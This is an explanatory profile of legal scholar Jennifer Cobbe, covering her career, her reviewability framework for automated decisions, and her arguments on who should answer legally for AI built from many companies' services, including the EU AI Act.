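# Jennifer Cobbe: career and work on law, accountability and AI supply chains

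## Who is Jennifer Cobbe, and how did she come to work in both law and computer science?

Jennifer Cobbe is a legal scholar at the University of Cambridge who works on the regulation of digital technology. She mainly asks whom the law can hold to account when software makes or shapes a decision about a person, especially when several companies each supplied part of it. She trained as a lawyer in Belfast, spent years in Cambridge's computer science department, and then moved to the university's Faculty of Law. She wrote most of her published work with computer scientists.

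As of November 2026, the University of Cambridge lists Cobbe as Associate Professor in Law and Technology. In October 2025 it still listed her as Assistant Professor. She is a fellow of the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law and belongs to the Faculty of Law's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law. She is also a research affiliate at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. In the 2026–27 academic year she runs a master's course in law called "Law, Technology & Society" and lectures to undergraduates on constitutional law.

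Cobbe describes her interests as power, political economy and the law around "informational capitalism", an economy in which data and control over information are main sources of profit and power. She is particularly concerned with how law helps build that economy and how it might regulate it better. She tells prospective doctoral students that she will ignore emails about crypto, blockchain, intellectual property or the use of AI in legal practice. Many academics in law and technology study tools for lawyers, but Cobbe has done little work on that subject apart from a chapter in a 2020 collection on whether law is computable.

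### From Belfast to Cambridge

Cobbe took a master's degree in Law and Governance and a doctorate in law at Queen's University Belfast. Her doctoral research examined the use of machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) in internet surveillance, and how that surveillance affects people and society. She studied surveillance by companies and by the state together, as related practices. Many lawyers would have studied only one, since the state is subject to constitutional and human rights law, while a company that profiles its users is subject mainly to data protection and consumer law.

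Cobbe's published work closest to her doctoral subject is *Casting the Dragnet*, an article she wrote alone for the journal *Public Law* in 2018. It concerns the Investigatory Powers Act, the British surveillance statute of November 2016, and particularly its scheme for keeping communications data in bulk and disclosing it to public authorities. Communications data is everything about a message except its content, including who contacted whom, when, from where and by what means. It can be very revealing. For example, calls to a debt adviser, then a bank, then a crisis line suggest that the caller has money problems and is in distress, even if nobody listened to the calls.

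The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings then bound British courts, had already decided two cases on schemes of this kind, *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Watson*. In *Watson* it rejected the general and indiscriminate retention of data. Governments could order retention only to fight serious crime, and a court or independent body had to review each request for access beforehand. In her article, Cobbe first works out what the two judgments require, then assesses the relevant parts of the Act against those requirements.

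The same question was already before the courts. According to the High Court judgment published by The National Archives, a claimant had challenged the Act in February 2017, and by July the government had conceded that Part 4, on retention, was inconsistent with EU law in two respects. In 2018 the High Court ruled that Part 4 was incompatible with EU law because the Act allowed access to retained data in cases that did not involve serious crime, and did not require independent review beforehand.

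Cobbe has used the method of that article since. She takes a standard that judges have already developed and compares a technical system with it, part by part. For automated decisions, she took the standard from English administrative law and proposed "reviewability", under which each stage of a decision process would keep the records that a reviewer needs.

By the spring of 2018, Cobbe was at Cambridge. openDemocracy, a website for which she wrote about surveillance and the power of internet companies, described her as co-ordinator of the university's Trustworthy Technologies strategic research initiative, which studied trust in computer and internet technologies. She joined the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group, a computer science research group, which listed her as co-ordinator of the Trust & Technology Initiative, apparently the same body under a different name. The group also listed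 her as a researcher and Affiliated Lecturer in the Computer Laboratory, the longtime name of Cambridge's computer science department. She later became a Senior Research Associate there. She joined Queens' College in 2019 and became Richard Fentiman Fellow in Law. In 2025–26 she directed the studies of the college's second- and third-year law students.

Cobbe seems to have moved to the Faculty of Law gradually. She taught there as an Assistant Professor in the 2023–24 academic year, and for a time she was also deputy director of the intellectual property centre. But *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023), a University of Cambridge interview from November of that academic year, still lists her as a member of the computer science department. The two posts most likely overlapped, as one University of Cambridge profile lists her as both an Assistant Professor in law and a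 researcher in computer science.

### A lawyer among engineers

Jatinder Singh leads the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group. Singh has a doctorate in computer science, on distributed systems and security, has studied some law, and once ran a medical IT start-up. According to the University of Cambridge, the group looks for ways to design and build technology that complies with the law, and tries to ground policy debates in what the technology can really do. Singh is now also a professor at the Research Centre for Trustworthy Data Science and Security in Germany, and Cambridge describes the group as spanning both places. At Cambridge, Singh teaches computer scientists a course called "Technology, Law & Society", which has nearly the same title as the course Cobbe runs for lawyers.

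A computer science group might want a lawyer on its staff, rather than as an outside adviser, largely because its members define their subject broadly. They study "algorithmic systems", meaning software together with the people and organisations that commission, build, run and use it. An engineer can examine the software, but whether the organisation had the power to make a decision, took the right things into account and kept adequate records are legal questions, and the answers affect what the engineer should build.

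A week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in spring 2018 shows the collaboration near its start. *Towards Accountable Systems* (Eyers, Millard and colleagues, 2018), the report that Cobbe helped to edit, describes lawyers and computer scientists spending the first day teaching each other the basics. Cobbe's working group on trust, which included her later co-author Michael Veale, chose a voice-controlled robotic vacuum cleaner as its case. The group wanted the microphone to have a clear off switch, which is a matter of design. It also wanted the manufacturer not to start selling owners' data after selling the device on a promise of privacy, which engineers cannot guarantee without a rule that somebody enforces.

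The division of labour was still visible five years later, in the 2023 interview. When asked what makes AI built from many companies' services hard to govern, Singh said that each company sees a different part of the whole and has to make decisions on partial information. Cobbe talked about how to create "the right obligations and responsibilities for the right people" when those people keep changing.

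Public research councils, chiefly the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, have provided much of the group's funding. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has also contributed. The insurer Aviva funded a project on fairness in machine learning, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, funded one on data leaking from household devices.

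Microsoft has also supported the group through the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, of which Cobbe has been a member. Queen Mary University of London's *Launch of the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre* describes a "virtual" centre that brings together Cambridge computer scientists and Queen Mary lawyers, in the belief that neither group could solve the hardest problems of cloud computing alone.

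Microsoft's funding matters because Microsoft is also one of the companies that Cobbe writes about. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) acknowledges the funding at the end, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the main firms on which everyone else has come to depend. It also criticises large providers for writing contracts that give them control while disclaiming responsibility. The funding does not appear to have softened the argument, but readers are still entitled to know about it.

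### The people she writes with

Singh co-wrote 23 of the 28 articles on Cobbe's list of selected publications, far more than any other co-author. These include a 2021 article on legal responsibility for "AI as a service", meaning AI models that run on a provider's computers and that customers use over the internet. Cobbe wrote three of the other articles alone: the surveillance article, a 2019 article on administrative law and automated government decisions, and a 2021 article on censorship by social media platforms. Her solo articles are mostly about the state and platforms. The work on records, services and supply chains is largely joint, so credit for those ideas belongs to the group as much as to her.

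Michael Veale, of University College London, wrote the 2023 supply chain paper with Cobbe and Singh. Michelle Seng Ah Lee joined the group as a doctoral student working on bias in machine learning, while also working part-time in risk analytics at the accountancy firm Deloitte. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which she wrote with Cobbe and Singh, contains the fullest version of the reviewability proposal. Chris Norval, who has a doctorate in human–computer interaction and worked as a data scientist in the games industry, wrote with Cobbe and Singh on the hidden suppliers behind online services (2020) and on how companies should present data to people who ask for it (2022).

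Heleen Janssen holds a doctorate in law and spent 14 years as a policy adviser and drafter of legislation in the Dutch Ministry of the Interior. She worked with Cobbe and others on two 2020 articles about personal data stores, products whose providers promise people control of their own data. The title of one article includes the question "a user-centric privacy utopia?"

Cobbe wrote a 2019 chapter with John Morison on the problems that "smart cities" raise for law and good government. She edited the *Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with Regine Paul and Emma Carmel, and she and Singh wrote a chapter for it on context in AI technologies.

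### Accountability, many hands, and control of data

Cobbe's arguments rely on a few concepts that she took from other people, and the most important is accountability. She uses the word in the political scientist Mark Bovens's sense, which is narrower than its everyday use, often as praise for someone open and responsible. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a restaurant owner shows a food inspector the kitchen and the temperature records, and the inspector asks about the fridge. The inspector can also close the restaurant, and the inspection would achieve little without that power.

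Bovens calls this accountability as a "mechanism", in contrast to accountability as a virtue. Researchers who think of accountability as a virtue have sometimes tried to build it into the technology and produce "accountable AI". Cobbe, Veale and Singh object that this reduces accountability to a technical feature, when the organisations responsible for the software should answer for it. They seem right, because a regulator can fine a company or order it to redesign its product, but cannot do anything comparable to a piece of software.

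Following Bovens, Cobbe and colleagues distinguished five kinds of accountability forum in 2021: elected politicians, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and civil society or individual people. Each needs different information. A judge deciding whether a benefits office acted lawfully will learn little from a description of the mathematics in its software, though another engineer might learn a lot.

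The "many hands" problem is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, lists the other three: treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and licence terms that let companies own software without liability for it. Nissenbaum feared that nobody would step forward to answer for a harm, some because they were dodging blame and others because they were unsure whether the fault was theirs.

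One of the working groups at Dagstuhl, which included Janssen, considered a front-door camera that recognises faces and lets in delivery drivers. If it lets in a burglar, the maker of the camera can blame the company that supplied the face recognition, that company can blame the installer, and the installer can blame the owner who never changed the settings. Eyers and colleagues report that the group counted 14 kinds of people and bodies who could or should answer for such a camera, from those who train designers to the courts. The group found no single measure that would solve the problem. Cobbe's later work examines the version of this problem in which the parties are separate companies, some of which do not know that the others exist.

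Data protection law assigns responsibility according to two roles. A "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a gym hires a mailing company to send its members a newsletter, the gym is the controller and the mailing company is a processor. If the mailing company then decides to use the addresses to advertise its own products, it becomes a controller for that use, whatever its contract with the gym says.

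Most of the legal duties fall on controllers, so a company has good reason to prefer being classed as a processor. Cobbe and colleagues argued in 2023 that providers of AI services try to present themselves as processors even when they use their customers' data for their own purposes, which would probably make them controllers in law.

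## How does she think automated decisions should be opened to review?

Cobbe thinks courts and regulators can review automated decisions much as English judges already review decisions by officials. She first argued this in 2019 for government decisions, then worked out with Singh and Lee which records such a review needs. In 2025 she and four co-authors examined how this record-keeping affects the people who have to do it.

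### Judging how a decision was made

In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales explained that an English court reviewing a public body's decision checks whether the process was flawed, the decision went beyond the body's legal powers, or it fell outside the range of reasonable responses. The court does not normally ask whether the decision was right. A council may lawfully refuse a grant that the judge would have paid, but the judge can strike down the refusal if the council relied on something irrelevant or let somebody else decide.

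*Administrative law and the machines of government* (Cobbe, 2019) applies the rules of administrative law to machine learning systems that make decisions for public bodies or help officials to make them. The rules suit software better than one might expect because judges developed them to review decisions made by humans, whose minds they cannot inspect either.

The rule on relevance requires a public body to consider everything relevant to a decision and nothing irrelevant. In *Venables*, which Cobbe cites, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary had acted unlawfully by giving weight to public petitions when setting the minimum time two young murderers would serve. A reviewer can apply the rule to a model's training data, the past cases it learned from. The data may include information the law forbids the body to consider, or leave out information the body must consider. The information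 entered about a particular person may have the same faults.

The model's output also has to be relevant, because the official takes it into account. For example, a score that predicts whether people will miss appointments does not help an official decide whether they are ill enough for a disability benefit. A reviewer can establish all of this from a list of the data and a description of the score, without knowing how the model combined the data. Data protection law, which Cobbe considers alongside administrative law, also requires the public body to keep personal data accurate and to use no more of it than is necessary for the purpose.

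A public body may not hand its decision to someone else unless the law allows it. Cobbe cites two cases about cinemas. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), the licensing authority had banned any film that the British Board of Film Censors had not approved, and the court held that it had given its power away. In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court accepted a similar condition because the council could still allow a film that the Board had not passed. Similarly, an official may use a risk score but must remain free to disagree with it. Parliament can change this by statute, as in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions.

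Officials who are free to disagree with a model may not do so. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, note that many government systems are only partly automated, with a person still involved in each decision. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. An official who could overrule the model but never does may, in effect, have handed over the decision. A court could test for this by finding out how often officials disagree with the model and how long they spend on each case, which again doesn't require anyone to explain the model.

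The rule against bias is harder to apply. English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, so a claimant does not have to prove what was in the decision-maker's mind, which helps when the decision-maker is software. But Sales describes this kind of bias as having a stake in the outcome, which software does not have. Someone who complains that a model treats one ethnic group worse than another probably has a better case under discrimination law, which Cobbe's article also covers. Either way, someone has to have kept the results, because, as Sales points out, an opaque system may have to make a great many decisions before anyone can see the pattern.

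### Twelve steps and four tests

Cobbe and Singh proposed reviewability in 2020 as a way to ensure that this evidence exists. They treated an automated decision as a process that begins before the decision itself, continues after it, and involves people as well as software. They acknowledged that putting the idea into practice would take significant further research.

The following year, Cobbe and colleagues turned the idea into a framework with four stages and twelve steps. The first stage, commissioning, covers procurement, problem definition and impact assessment. The second, model building, covers data collection, pre-processing (cleaning and preparing the data), training and testing. The third, decision-making, covers the system's deployment, its use in particular cases and the consequences. The fourth, investigation, covers audit and disclosure. At each step, the organisation works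 out what a later reviewer would need to know and arranges to record it.

Part of the reason for doing this in advance is to prevent what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity", where information is missing because nobody thought to keep it. If an official overrules a model and does not write down why, an investigator two years later may be unable to find out. Sales gives three more familiar reasons why people cannot see how a system reached its result: the owner keeps it secret, the people looking at it cannot read code, or it is too complex for any human to follow. Unwitting opacity is probably the easiest kind to prevent, since doing so takes planning rather than a scientific advance or a fight over trade secrets.

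Recording everything would not solve the problem. Cobbe and colleagues draw on earlier research into a "transparency paradox", in which an organisation provides so much information that the important parts become hard to find. If a council answered a complaint with four million log entries, the person complaining would be no better off, even if the council was not trying to hide anything.

The framework therefore sets four tests for a useful record. It has to be relevant to the particular relationship between the organisation and whoever is holding it to account. It has to be accurate, which includes being correct, complete and representative. It should be proportionate to the transparency the situation calls for. And the people who receive it must be able to understand it.

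### An invented example

Suppose that a council makes discretionary hardship payments to tenants who have fallen behind with their rent. It buys a model that scores each application from 0 to 100 for the risk that the applicant has understated their income. A cleaner with irregular hours applies, the model produces a score of 82, and an officer refuses the claim. Under the framework, the council's records might look like this:

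| Stage | Step | Record in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement | What the council asked the supplier for, and its contractual right to see the supplier's records |
| | Problem definition | Why the council chose to predict understated income |
| | Impact assessment | Likely effects on disabled people, part-time workers and others |
| Model building | Data collection | The source of the training data: past claims that fraud investigators had picked out |
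| | Pre-processing | The supplier's removal of claims with incomplete payslips |
| | Training | The type of model, its settings and its version number |
| | Testing | Error rates for all applicants, and for those with irregular pay |
| Decision-making | Deployment | The score that triggers a warning, and the guidance for officers |
| | Use | The cleaner's details, the score, the officer's reasons and the time spent on the file |
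| | Consequences | The refusal, any appeal and any later eviction |
| Investigation | Audit | What the auditors checked and found |
| | Disclosure | What the council told people about the system, and when |

The cleaner needs only a small part of this: the officer's reasons, the personal details the council relied on, and instructions for challenging the refusal. If the letter gives a monthly income of £2,900, the cleaner may see that the council counted a single payment of back pay as regular wages, and can then correct the mistake without learning anything about the model.

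A court would want to know what the council's policy was, what information the officer had and what the officer did with it. If the officer had the file open for 40 seconds and wrote only "high score", the court might well conclude that the model had made the decision.

A regulator would be more interested in the claims as a whole. The model learned from people whom investigators already suspected, and the supplier dropped claims with incomplete payslips, which probably included many from people with irregular work. If the test results also show that the model wrongly flags these workers three times as often as others, the regulator has grounds to make the council change the system. The cleaner could hardly have discovered this from one refusal, and the council might not be able to either if the supplier kept the records to itself.

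Good records also have to reach the judge. According to Sales, courts reviewing government decisions do not ordinarily order public bodies to disclose documents and seldom hear expert evidence. They rely on the "duty of candour", which requires a public body to explain all the relevant facts. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) report that the British government has used at least 55 automated systems. They would strengthen the duty of candour with software audits and require an impact assessment before the government uses a system. Cobbe's framework already includes assessments and audits, but some legal compulsion seems necessary, because a council has little reason to keep records voluntarily if it expects them to lose it a court case.

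### Would an explanation of the model be better?

Many computer scientists have tried to solve the problem of opaque decisions with explainable AI, a set of methods for showing how a model reaches its results. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, distinguish two versions. One uses a model simple enough for a person to follow. The other keeps a complicated model and adds a technique that explains each result afterwards, for example by identifying the factor that affected it most or a change that would have reversed it.

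Cobbe and Singh accepted that explanations could be useful in some contexts, but objected that an explanation is mostly about the model, while the legal questions are about the whole process. In the invented case, an explanation might correctly state that irregular pay had raised the cleaner's score by 30 points, but it would not cover the officer's 40 seconds or how the supplier chose its training data. Those two facts would probably help a lawyer more than the 30 points.

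Lima and colleagues add that explanations given after a decision may make accountability worse. People tend to blame whoever appears to have acted for reasons, so they may blame a system that seems to give reasons when the blame belongs to its developers. An explanation can also suggest that the people affected by a decision had control over it when they had none. Lima and colleagues infer this from earlier research on how people assign blame, and they still consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use.

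Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that people are sometimes entitled to know why. Suppose the cleaner's records are all in order, with the correct income figure and an officer who read the file carefully and gave the score some weight. Neither the cleaner nor the officer knows why the score was 82, so the officer could not tell how much weight it deserved. A list of inputs might show that the model had the cleaner's postcode, but not whether the postcode made the difference.

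The law partly supports this reply. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, as Sales explains, but a statute or fairness can create one. In *Doody*, the House of Lords required a Home Secretary who set the length of a prisoner's punishment to show "how his mind is working". Sales sees a tension between such a duty and models that nobody can understand. Disclosing a model's source code and training data may not resolve it, because AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) treats it as an open question whether they could ever count as reasons.

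For decisions that require reasons, the defenders seem to be right that records of the process are not enough. But this is a stronger argument for simple models than for explanations added afterwards. Lima and colleagues also end by calling for models that people can interpret, and a record of how such a model works is already an explanation. If a public body owes people reasons and nobody can explain its model, it should probably not use that model for the decision. In most other cases, a reviewer would learn more from the records than from an explanation added afterwards.

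### How record-keeping changes the people who do it

Reviewability depends on staff making honest records, and *Accountability Capture*, published in October 2025, gives some reason to worry about that. Cobbe wrote the paper with Norval, Singh, Anjali Mazumder of the Alan Turing Institute, and Shreya Chappidi, the doctoral student who led the work. It starts from Philip Agre's 1993 observation that computers cannot simply track work as they find it. Somebody first has to break the work into units that a computer can record, and then get people to work in those units. Once the recording starts, people adapt to it, and managers use the results to revise the scheme.

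Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for cases where the need to account for an algorithmic system reorganises work. They give the example of employers who use badge records to check that staff come to the office. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", which means tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon then redefined a visit as lasting at least two hours.

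To see whether it happens in practice, they recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. They screened this group for experience working with or managing algorithmic systems, and surveyed 100 of those who qualified. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

Most respondents (87%) said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its systems, and 47% said that it kept some records by hand. Organisations kept these records mostly for their own benefit. While 74% of respondents said that the records helped to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 47% said that they were used to monitor or improve the performance of staff, only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance.

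Record-keeping had mixed effects. Of the 58 respondents who said it had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 of the 100 respondents said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described an "Orwellian feeling", and another had seen people alter large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

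These figures are rough because respondents described their own experience, often reporting on colleagues, and the survey had no comparison group. It covered all kinds of record-keeping, including customer details and financial data, so it did not specifically test Cobbe's framework. Still, it suggests that evasion is common enough for anyone designing such a scheme to plan for it.

Only 15% of respondents said that their organisation was failing to record something that it should or would prefer to record. Chappidi and colleagues read this as a sign of fairly high satisfaction, but it may also reflect unwitting opacity, because people who have not thought to record something will not usually report that it is missing.

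Chappidi and colleagues qualify the 2021 framework without overturning it. They still regard records as essential to accountability, but their findings make the test of accuracy much harder to pass. If the council in the invented example starts to measure how long officers spend on each file, some officers will leave files open while they do other things, and the judge will lose the best evidence that the model was making the decisions. An auditor would have to check the records against something that staff cannot easily alter.

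The findings also make proportionality relevant to employees, because an organisation can collect only the records a reviewer needs and still use them to put pressure on staff. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit the use of these records to monitor workers, and regular checks that the categories still describe the work properly.

Keeping fewer records would protect privacy, but it can prevent review. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force that used face recognition and, to protect privacy, deleted the images of people whom the system did not recognise. This made the system harder to check for unfairness.

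## Who does she think should answer for AI built from many companies' services?

Cobbe thinks that each company should answer for the part of an AI system that it controls, whatever its contracts say. This would probably give more responsibility to the few large companies that run the models and less to the small businesses that rent them. In 2021, she and Singh examined the large companies' position in EU law. In 2023, they and Veale described how companies combine to produce AI and why courts and regulators struggle to hold any of them to account.

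### Renting out a model

A business that buys AI as a service sends the provider data, such as a photograph, and gets back an answer, such as the position of each face. The provider charges for each request, usually on standard terms, and rarely checks who the customer is or what the answers are for.

Cobbe and Singh argue in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021) that providers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of this processing, which means they decide together why and how to use personal data and share the legal duties. Providers' contracts usually describe them only as processors.

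The argument relies on rulings in which the CJEU looked at the facts rather than just the contracts. Cobbe and colleagues summarised these rulings in 2023 as meaning that a company can be a controller because it influenced the processing, even without access to the data. It is normally responsible only for the stages it influenced. A provider that keeps its customers' photographs to improve its own model is therefore probably a controller for that use, jointly with the customer if they have a common interest in it and separately if they do not. But the provider's description of its own role can be overridden only if somebody sues or a regulator investigates.

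Cobbe and Singh also argued in 2021 that AI providers have no protection from liability when customers use their services illegally. EU law protects a company that stores material for its users, as long as the company is passive and does not know that the material is illegal. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), which Cobbe and Singh co-wrote, had described the law as uncertain but explained why an AI provider might not qualify. In cases involving Google and eBay, the CJEU indicated that a company could lose the protection by taking an active role. An AI provider does more than store a photograph, because its model classifies the photograph's contents or makes a prediction from them.

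A more recent ruling partly supports them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the CJEU held in December 2025 that online marketplaces are controllers when they use the personal data in users' advertisements for their own commercial purposes, and that they cannot use the rules that protect hosts to avoid their data protection duties. An AI provider that profits from its customers' data is in a similar position. But the ruling was about data protection, and customers can use a model illegally in many other ways.

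Providers also have a legal reason not to find out what their customers are doing. Javadi and colleagues suggested several signs of misuse that a provider could look for. A customer that keeps searching for one person's face may be tracking that person, and one that looks for both faces and placards may be watching a protest. But a provider that finds something illegal has to act quickly or lose whatever legal protection it has, so it may prefer to "play dumb". Data protection law also makes monitoring harder. For especially sensitive data, the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people in the pictures, and it cannot identify them without processing the pictures first.

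### One exam and the companies behind it

By 2023, Cobbe and colleagues were studying whole supply chains: all the organisations, linked by flows of data, that together produce, deploy and use an AI system. They describe chains in which the companies depend on one another and the arrangement keeps changing. They also describe how the largest providers work in many markets and control several stages of production, and how more and more chains run through the same few providers.

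One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that a company builds on Amazon's face recognition and sells to universities. Suppose a university in Dublin buys such software from a small firm. During an exam, the software sends pictures from each student's webcam to a large provider's face recognition service, to check that the right person is taking the exam and that nobody else is in the room. The provider trained its model on photographs labelled by a contractor's workers abroad. It also rents servers to the small firm, and it may keep the exam pictures to improve the model.

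The small firm cannot run its product without the provider, but the provider has many other customers and would lose little if this one left. Cobbe and colleagues think this imbalance gives the provider power over the firm and matters more than who owns which piece of technology.

Now suppose the model is worse at recognising people with dark skin. It fails to match a student to the photograph on file, and the software locks the student out. Every application that uses the service has the same fault, so the student may also have trouble logging in to a bank. The firm may not notice until students complain, and even then it may not know whether the fault lies in the model, the webcam or its own software. If the provider has updated the model since the firm last tested it, the test results may no longer apply.

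In *Out of Context* (2023), another paper from Cobbe's group, Lewicki, Lee and colleagues show how easy it is to miss a fault like this. They tested four commercial services that estimate people's ages from photographs. When they sorted the results by race alone, they saw no obvious differences. Amazon's service, for example, was wrong by an average of seven to nine years in each group. But among people over 60, its average error was almost 20 years for Asian faces and more than 15 for the other groups, compared with about five or six years for younger people. Face++, a competing service, had roughly similar errors for both age groups, so older faces are not necessarily so much harder to judge.

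The provider could add age to its next round of tests, but it could not test for everything that might matter to a customer, such as glasses or facial tattoos. A customer may know what matters in its own case, but usually cannot retrain the model or see how the provider tested it. Lewicki and colleagues conclude that a service designed to suit everyone will often treat some people unfairly.

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. The university knows the small firm and may know which face recognition service it uses, but knows nothing about the workers who labelled the photographs. The face recognition provider receives images of faces and may not know that they come from an exam.

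This is a problem for laws that require a company to assess the risks of its system. The provider can find out how often the model fails and for whom, and the university knows what happens to a student when it fails, but neither knows both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for AI supply chains. That seems too strong, because the firm could test its product on volunteers of different ages and skin colours, and the university could have a member of staff check the identity of anyone the software rejects. Neither precaution requires anyone to see the whole chain, although the provider's other customers still wouldn't learn about the fault from them.

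### Control without responsibility

No single company controls the whole supply chain, so Cobbe and her colleagues want the law to divide responsibility according to what each company does. They do not think every company involved should answer for the result. For example, if a firm that uses AI to assess students could move its files to another company's servers without changing any student's result, the server company is a less urgent concern than the owner of the model.

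They also think large providers set things up so that they keep control while avoiding responsibility. Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about software licences in the 1990s, but a program on a disc kept working after the sale. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can change it, raise the price or cut off a customer at any time, and its standard contract usually gives it the right to do so. In the same contract, the provider disclaims liability for what happens when people use the service.

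Providers can also spread the work across borders to take advantage of weaker laws, a practice Cobbe and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage. They may send data labelling to countries where workers have less protection, or put data centres where water and energy are cheap and planning rules are lax. EU data protection law applies to some companies outside the EU, but regulators find it hard to enforce the law there.

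In her November 2023 interview with the University of Cambridge, Cobbe said that only Amazon, Microsoft, Google and "a handful of others" had the computing power and data to develop or run advanced AI and offer it as a service. She thought this limited the chances of AI serving society "rather than select commercial interests". She called for legal intervention and for ways to monitor how much power these companies were gaining over supply chains.

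### The AI Act as passed

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when the 2023 paper appeared, and Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposal for placing duties on the wrong companies. A business that used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could have become responsible for the underlying system, including its training and testing. It could not have met those duties because it controlled neither, while the company that built the system would have had no duties. Cobbe and colleagues expected some businesses to claim that they complied anyway, since the proposal relied heavily on companies assessing themselves.

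The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with part of this criticism. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers must document how they trained and tested these models, and give information to businesses that adapt them. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must also evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

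Under Article 25, a business that repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, much as in the proposal. But the original provider now has to help it with information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large provider can easily put that in its standard terms, so it may be able to avoid the duty with the kind of contract Cobbe objects to.

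The Act treats software that monitors students for cheating as high-risk, so the small firm in Dublin would have the heaviest duties. The university would have to follow the firm's instructions, supervise the software, and suspend it if risks emerged. The face recognition model does only one kind of task, so the rules for general-purpose models probably do not cover it. Its owner would have to agree in writing with the firm on the information and access the firm needs, but the firm would be negotiating with the company that also runs its servers.

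Another difficulty arises when a business modifies a general-purpose model, for example by training it further on its own data. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, find it unclear how much a business can change the model before the law treats the business as the provider of a new one. They propose a test based on both the computing power used and whether the change creates or increases a risk.

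The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems have not started. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Cobbe's criticism is therefore out of date for general-purpose models, whose developers now have their own duties. It still applies to businesses like the exam firm, which will be responsible for a high-risk product built on someone else's model. Even for general-purpose models, Reed and colleagues point out that the information developers must provide is generic. A developer can describe known biases in its training data, but probably cannot predict how they will affect a particular bank's customers.

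### The market since 2023

Some of the market details in the 2023 paper are out of date. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud, and that businesses could buy its commercial services only there. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues found that OpenAI now also offers its models through Google Cloud, and they quote an April press report that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is no longer exclusive. OpenAI now depends less on one company, but Google was already among the three that most worried Cobbe.

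Cen and colleagues also tried to measure the supply chain as a whole. They searched the web for news and company announcements about 36 developers of AI models, and used a language model to extract business relationships from them. After filtering, the dataset contained 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links, dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most links, followed by Amazon. Among companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 80% of the links. Concentration fell during 2023 but has mostly risen since, even as more organisations have joined the network.

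This gives some support to the claim that supply chains are consolidating. But the search started from large AI developers, which would make them look central, and it could not find private deals. Cen and colleagues also counted links without weighing them by value, so a small trial could count as much as a contract worth billions. They expect a measure based on revenue to show even more concentration.

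Their map also includes companies further up the chain than the cloud companies the 2023 paper concentrated on. When they ranked organisations by who supplies whom, the chipmaker TSMC came top. A regulator that dealt only with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would miss companies that all three may depend on.

### How could the law hold them to account?

Cobbe and colleagues say they want to change what researchers in the field focus on. They say they offer no concrete technical or organisational proposals, but they do discuss some partial remedies. Providers could check their customers' identities and intentions, as banks do. Companies could also keep records of where data goes, as *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) had already proposed. For the locked-out student, these records might show which service received the picture, what it sent back and what the exam software did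 next. They would extend reviewability beyond a single organisation, but only if every company in the chain kept them and agreed to share them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers look at how a developer releases its system. Cobbe's 2023 paper is mostly about services, where a provider runs a model for its customers and can monitor them or cut them off. A developer that lets anyone download its model gives up most of that control. If responsibility should follow control, that developer should probably answer for how it built the model, but for less of what people later do with it.

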